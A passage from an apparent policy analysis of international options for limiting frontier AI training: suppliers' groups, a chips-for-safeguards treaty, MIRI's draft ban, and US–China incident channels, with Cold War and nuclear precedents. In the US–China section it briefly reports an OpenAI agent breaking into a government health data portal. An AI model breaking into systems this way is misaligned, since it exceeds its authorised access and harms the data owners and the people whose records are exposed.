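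China has leverage in any such negotiation. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. It also has alternatives to the American group. WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica and has signed the Call.

China may be absent from the Call because its leaders have doubts about foreign verification, or because they see no point in accepting limits before the United States does. Its objection to closed groups does not explain the absence, since the Call is open to every state and would work through the UN.

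The US government rejects all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025. In June 2026 the United States persuaded nearly three dozen countries to endorse growth-friendly policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg has called the EU's AI Act an innovation killer. The US government has been more willing to deal with China directly. VOA reports that the two have discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, which is not yet working.

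The United Kingdom may try to bring the camps together. It signed the San Francisco Declaration, took part in the Paris meeting and has an AI Security Institute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Stanciuc. The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU, but not Taiwan.

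## Forms an agreement could take

Governments that accepted a shared safety limit would still have to decide who enforces it and against whom. One option is a suppliers' group, whose members agree on what to sell to whom and apply those rules through their own export licences. A treaty could go further and promise chips to any country that accepts safeguards. Belfield (2024) calls this a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the treaty's text and the reasons for it. The United States and China could also start with an understanding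 between themselves, which suppliers and hosting states would join later.

| Design | Who must join | What they give up | What they gain | How a breach is found and punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' group | States that make tools, memory and chips | Freedom to license sales alone | Assurance that other members will not take refused orders | Tip-offs and intelligence; each state prosecutes its own firms |
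| Secure Chips Agreement | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Unregulated frontier training; secrecy about chips | Continued supply of new chips | Chip registry and audits; loss of chip imports |
| MIRI draft | United States and China, then nearly every state | Large training runs and some AI research | Assurance that rivals have stopped too | Inspectors, intelligence and informants; sanctions, then disruption |
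| US–China understanding | United States and China | So far, some secrecy about serious incidents | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Each side's own intelligence; no agreed penalty |

### Suppliers' groups since the Cold War

From 1949 the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was not based on a treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, agreed on lists of goods, and a member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item.

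CoCom's best-known failure began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The first machines cost about $17 million, and the licence papers described them as a simpler model that CoCom allowed. CoCom had no inspectors and learned of the sale only at the end of 1985, when a man who had worked for the trading company involved wrote to it. Japan at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. It prosecuted after American pressure, but the company got a small fine and two employees got suspended sentences. The US Congress imposed harsher penalties, banning imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and shutting the parent company out of most US government contracts.

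CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later with looser rules. Members tell each other about some of the sales they refuse, but none can veto another's exports. They can add items to the control lists only by consensus, and Russia, which is a member, has blocked many new controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have therefore adopted some of those controls nationally. Taiwan and China are outside the arrangement. Wassenaar would be poorly suited to a safety limit, because one member could block every update and two of the most important states would have no say.

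The Nuclear Suppliers Group is closer to what a safety limit needs, because its rules depend mainly on what conditions the buyer accepts, whereas CoCom's depended on who the buyer was. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The group now has 48 members. A buyer normally has to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whatever its alliances.

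The Nuclear Suppliers Group has bent its rules for powerful members. In 2008 the United States persuaded it to exempt India, which had nuclear weapons and did not accept inspections of all its facilities. China joined in 2004 and kept selling reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an older deal covered them. The guidelines are not legally binding, so other members could only object.

A group for AI chips would also have trouble restricting American developers, because US export licences do not cover domestic sales, such as chips that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas. To treat American and Chinese developers alike, the group would have to rely on licences from Taiwan, which packages nearly all AI chips. Taiwan would be very unlikely to act against American buyers without US consent.

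### How long a joint refusal lasts

A simple model shows what a suppliers' group could achieve against a developer that refused safety tests. The figures are invented but not far from current ones. Members make 24 million H100-equivalents a year and outsiders make 1 million, so members make 96% of the total. Outsiders double their output every year. The refused developer starts with no chips and can buy a fifth of outsiders' output.

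Once it has enough chips, the developer trains for 100 days at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. Each H100-equivalent then performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 290,000 of them. The table shows how long the developer needs to collect the chips, and how much faster it could collect them if the members' share of the same total were only 80%.

| Limit on training | H100-equivalents needed | Members make 96% | Members make 80% |
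|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 7 to 8 weeks | 11 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 15 months | 3 to 4 months |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.9 million | 3 years 11 months | 1 year 11 months |

The members' power depends on how many chips outsiders make in total and how many the developer needs, so the members' share alone is a misleading measure of it. If the members' output grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, their share would rise to about 98% in the fourth year, yet the limit of 10²⁸ FLOP would fail that same year.

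The assumption that the developer starts with nothing favors the group. The chips missing from Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, would be almost four times the number needed for the 10²⁶ run. Refusal probably could not enforce a limit that low. For a higher limit, it could delay a determined developer by one to four years, giving the group time to bring in the outside producers.

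A member might also break ranks. Suppose the developer offers one member's chip company $3 billion more than other customers would pay. Such a premium is plausible, since smuggled servers already cost up to twice the normal price. Selling pays if

*gain > probability of discovery × penalty*.

If the other members would discover one in four such sales, the penalty has to exceed $12 billion to deter them. If they would discover four in five, $3.75 billion is enough. Better chip tracking therefore allows a smaller penalty. Other members could make the penalty very large by withholding tools, memory or packaging, but only if they were willing to disrupt their own supply chains. The eventual punishment cost the Toshiba group far more than a $17 million sale could have earned it, so Toshiba Machine probably thought discovery very unlikely.

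A single sale of 290,000 H100-equivalents would end the 10²⁷ limit immediately instead of after 15 months. Members also become more tempted to sell over time, because once outsiders can supply enough chips anyway, a member that keeps refusing loses money without preventing anything.

### Chips in exchange for safeguards

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members to export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states only under IAEA safeguards. Belfield proposes applying the same rule to AI chips. An International AI Agency would set standards for regulating frontier training, and members would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to countries that met them. A country that failed to meet the standards could buy again once it complied.

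The agreement could start with the five states that dominate the supply chain. Belfield expects them to join because they share a fear of dangerous models and do not want their own regulated developers to lose business to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies with lax rules. Importers would join to keep buying chips. Belfield would begin with a registry of chips, and reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta might be enough to create it. If a chip went missing, the last company recorded as holding it would be responsible. Random audits and security features on the chips would come later, and members would cut off countries outside the agency only in the final stage.

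Belfield argues that a cut-off would work because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations replace old ones so quickly that a developer without fresh supplies soon falls behind. This argument is convincing if the aim is to keep a country away from the frontier, but much less so for a fixed limit, because old chips can still perform 10²⁶ operations, only more slowly. Chinese companies have also stockpiled components, such as the 10 million stacks of foreign memory they bought before the 2024 controls.

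When Belfield made this proposal, a presidential order required American developers to report their largest training runs, and Belfield assumed that such rules would grow stricter. President Trump has since revoked the order, and the White House Accord is voluntary. If the agency judged countries on their national laws today, the United States might not qualify to import the chips its own companies design. Exempting the United States would repeat what many countries resent about the NPT, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Belfield acknowledges that objection and expects states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to dislike the limits.

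China would probably remain outside the agreement. Belfield gives three reasons: general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. The agreement would let China earn access to chips by proving compliance, but Belfield builds it on the existing export controls and pairs it with a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models themselves. Chinese officials would have reason to see this as a way to keep the United States and its allies ahead.

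### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The MIRI draft is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see all the code and have supervised access to the data.

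These limits are very low. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They chose a low figure because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms get more capability from each operation. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To slow this, the draft also bans some research on AI methods. They consider such bans normally a bad idea but necessary here.

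Members would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues say hardly any individuals own that many, but the threshold will cover more buyers as chips improve. By the chip counts in the US remote-access rule, a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips equals about 27 H100s. Many universities and medium-sized companies could soon own a machine that must go into a monitored building, though they could still use it remotely.

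The draft treats chipmaking tools more strictly than AI chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for much longer. Members could normally sell each other chips, as long as the treaty's technical body approved and tracked each transfer. A sale of tools would need the consent of an Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the tools or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a complete supply chain with imported tools, and then withdraw. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor tools. The council could also cap total chip production so that no member built up a large reserve.

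The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Either could block a decision of the technical body, and both would have to approve new initiatives. Under the draft, ASML could not sell a lithography machine to a factory in South Korea or Taiwan without approval from both Washington and Beijing. Taiwan would be unlikely to accept a Chinese veto over TSMC's equipment. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections through a side agreement, as it does for its nuclear sites, but that would not remove the veto. The Netherlands and South Korea might get seats later, since the council could admit states with leverage over AI. They would probably ask for seats before opening their factories to inspectors.

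Members would look for violations with inspectors, satellites, informants and interviews with researchers. If monitors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft allows sanctions against a state that violated the treaty, or a non-member that worked towards superintelligence, and ultimately action to disrupt the project. A state that feared such action might hide its work better or mistake an inspection for preparation to attack. Dispute procedures are supposed to reduce that risk.

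Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They propose starting with transparency measures. The draft is most useful for showing how much a complete halt would require. A rule requiring safety tests above 10²⁶ FLOP would need far fewer inspections and could exempt most small clusters.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

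In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The United States had proposed the channel before the summit. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that the US trade representative ruled out discussing export controls on chips and chip tools in the AI talks. That keeps safety separate from the trade dispute but leaves the supply chain out of the talks.

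Paul Triolo, a China policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. A likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. The breach of Hugging Face has made this a practical concern, and Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal.

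On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen about a week later and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it would be hard to show that either side had broken it.

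Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. In September two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals, which The Straits Times described in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a common definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has endorsed the proposals. They cover how military systems behave and would not require either country to open its data centres to inspectors.

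Even modest talks could fail. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China's military did not take a call from the US defence secretary during the 2023 spy balloon incident, although the two countries had a hotline for such crises. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage, but the promise did not last, partly because neither trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. A safety limit based on measurable quantities, such as the number of chips or computing operations, would avoid that weakness.

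Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for talks. The seven former US officials thought only nuclear risks and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software had a better than even chance of productive talks. The six people involved in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials have seen more official talks fail. Across both groups, topics such as chemical and biological threats and misuse by non-state groups scored well on feasibility and value combined. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise recommends a short list of technical risks and the exchange of testing methods.

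The United States and China could agree that developers must run a common biological test on every model above a certain amount of compute. Suppliers and hosting states could then add the test to licences and cloud contracts without choosing a side. This is speculation for now. Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Kimmel warns that Beijing may see any deal on compute as a covert way to contain China.

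### Who should move first

One reason to start with the United States and China is that they have received about 82% of the AI compute installed since 2022, so a treaty among everyone else would cover less than a fifth of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years, so an agreement between the two would give others time to join. The NPT developed in a similar order. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and smaller states then negotiated changes.

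Supporters of starting with middle powers can reply that the great powers may never begin. Canada and Norway were prominent in the campaign for the 1997 landmine ban, which most countries have joined, though the United States, Russia and China have not. However, each member could destroy its own mines without the great powers. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is probably a closer comparison for a limit on frontier training, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

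Middle powers could still do much of the preparation. The states behind the Call for Control could agree on a format for chip registers, train inspectors and test models to a common standard. The Netherlands could try out a safety clause in ASML's export licences. If Washington and Beijing later agreed on a numerical limit, they would have a working system for applying it.

Belfield's order lies between these two, starting with the United States and its allies. The IAEA's history offers some support for this order. The United States and seven other states prepared the first draft of the agency's statute, then brought the Soviet Union, India and others into the negotiations before adopting it. Allies who want China to join an AI agreement would need to invite it while the text could still change.

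American policy limits all these routes. The United States told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI, and Trump has since said that the country opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. This position seems to rule out an agency with power over American developers. A suppliers' group that worked through national licences, or a bilateral understanding, would be easier to reconcile with it. Even the MIRI draft gives the United States a veto over the technical body, although the body's director could tighten some limits for 30 days in an emergency.

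### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Both nuclear weapons and frontier AI depend on an input that is hard to make. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium and notes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated. The dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

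Nuclear inspection practices also carry over fairly well to data centres. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and monitors over 700 declared facilities. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts are in the same range, so inspecting the largest sites would be a similar-sized task. Nuclear inspectors also work in commercial plants whose owners want to protect trade secrets. However, the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree on its standard inspection arrangement, in the early 1970s.

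The comparison with the IAEA is weaker on what inspectors would count. The IAEA uses fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. Chips have no such fixed quantity because the number needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Nuclear inspectors can also tell weapons-grade uranium from ordinary reactor fuel by measuring how enriched it is, but the same AI chip can switch between running a customer service bot and training a model. AI inspectors would therefore have to monitor how chips are used as well as who has them.

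Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, whereas stolen plutonium makes only a limited number of bombs. Controls on chips are easier to enforce in one respect, because chips become obsolete. A country cut off from suppliers falls behind within a few years, while plutonium remains usable for decades.

How effective an agreement has to be depends on its purpose. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it, yet many people consider the treaty a success because far more countries could have built them. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could end humanity, so by their standard a treaty that failed four times would be useless. An agreement that required tests and secure data centres would still prevent a good deal of harm if it failed as often as the NPT.

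### Whether only a crisis will move governments

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects deadly AI mistakes to recur until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Liao was speaking about military AI, but the history of arms control supports the view more widely. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India's nuclear test, and the IAEA gained broader inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. The NPT, however, followed years of negotiation rather than one disaster.

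A crisis would not necessarily produce a shared limit. In June 2026, concern about Anthropic's newest models led the US government to block foreign users. This protected the United States but did not bind American developers to any shared rules. The breach of Hugging Face in July may have strengthened the case for an incident channel, but it did not lead to inspections or limits on training.

Waiting also makes an agreement harder to enforce, because more chips will be in unknown places. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as new training. They want a text ready before leaders ask for one. That kind of preparation helped after India's nuclear test in 1974. Another committee of nuclear exporters had been working on a list of sensitive goods since 1971 and published it within months of the test, so the suppliers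 who met in London in 1975 already had a list to build on.
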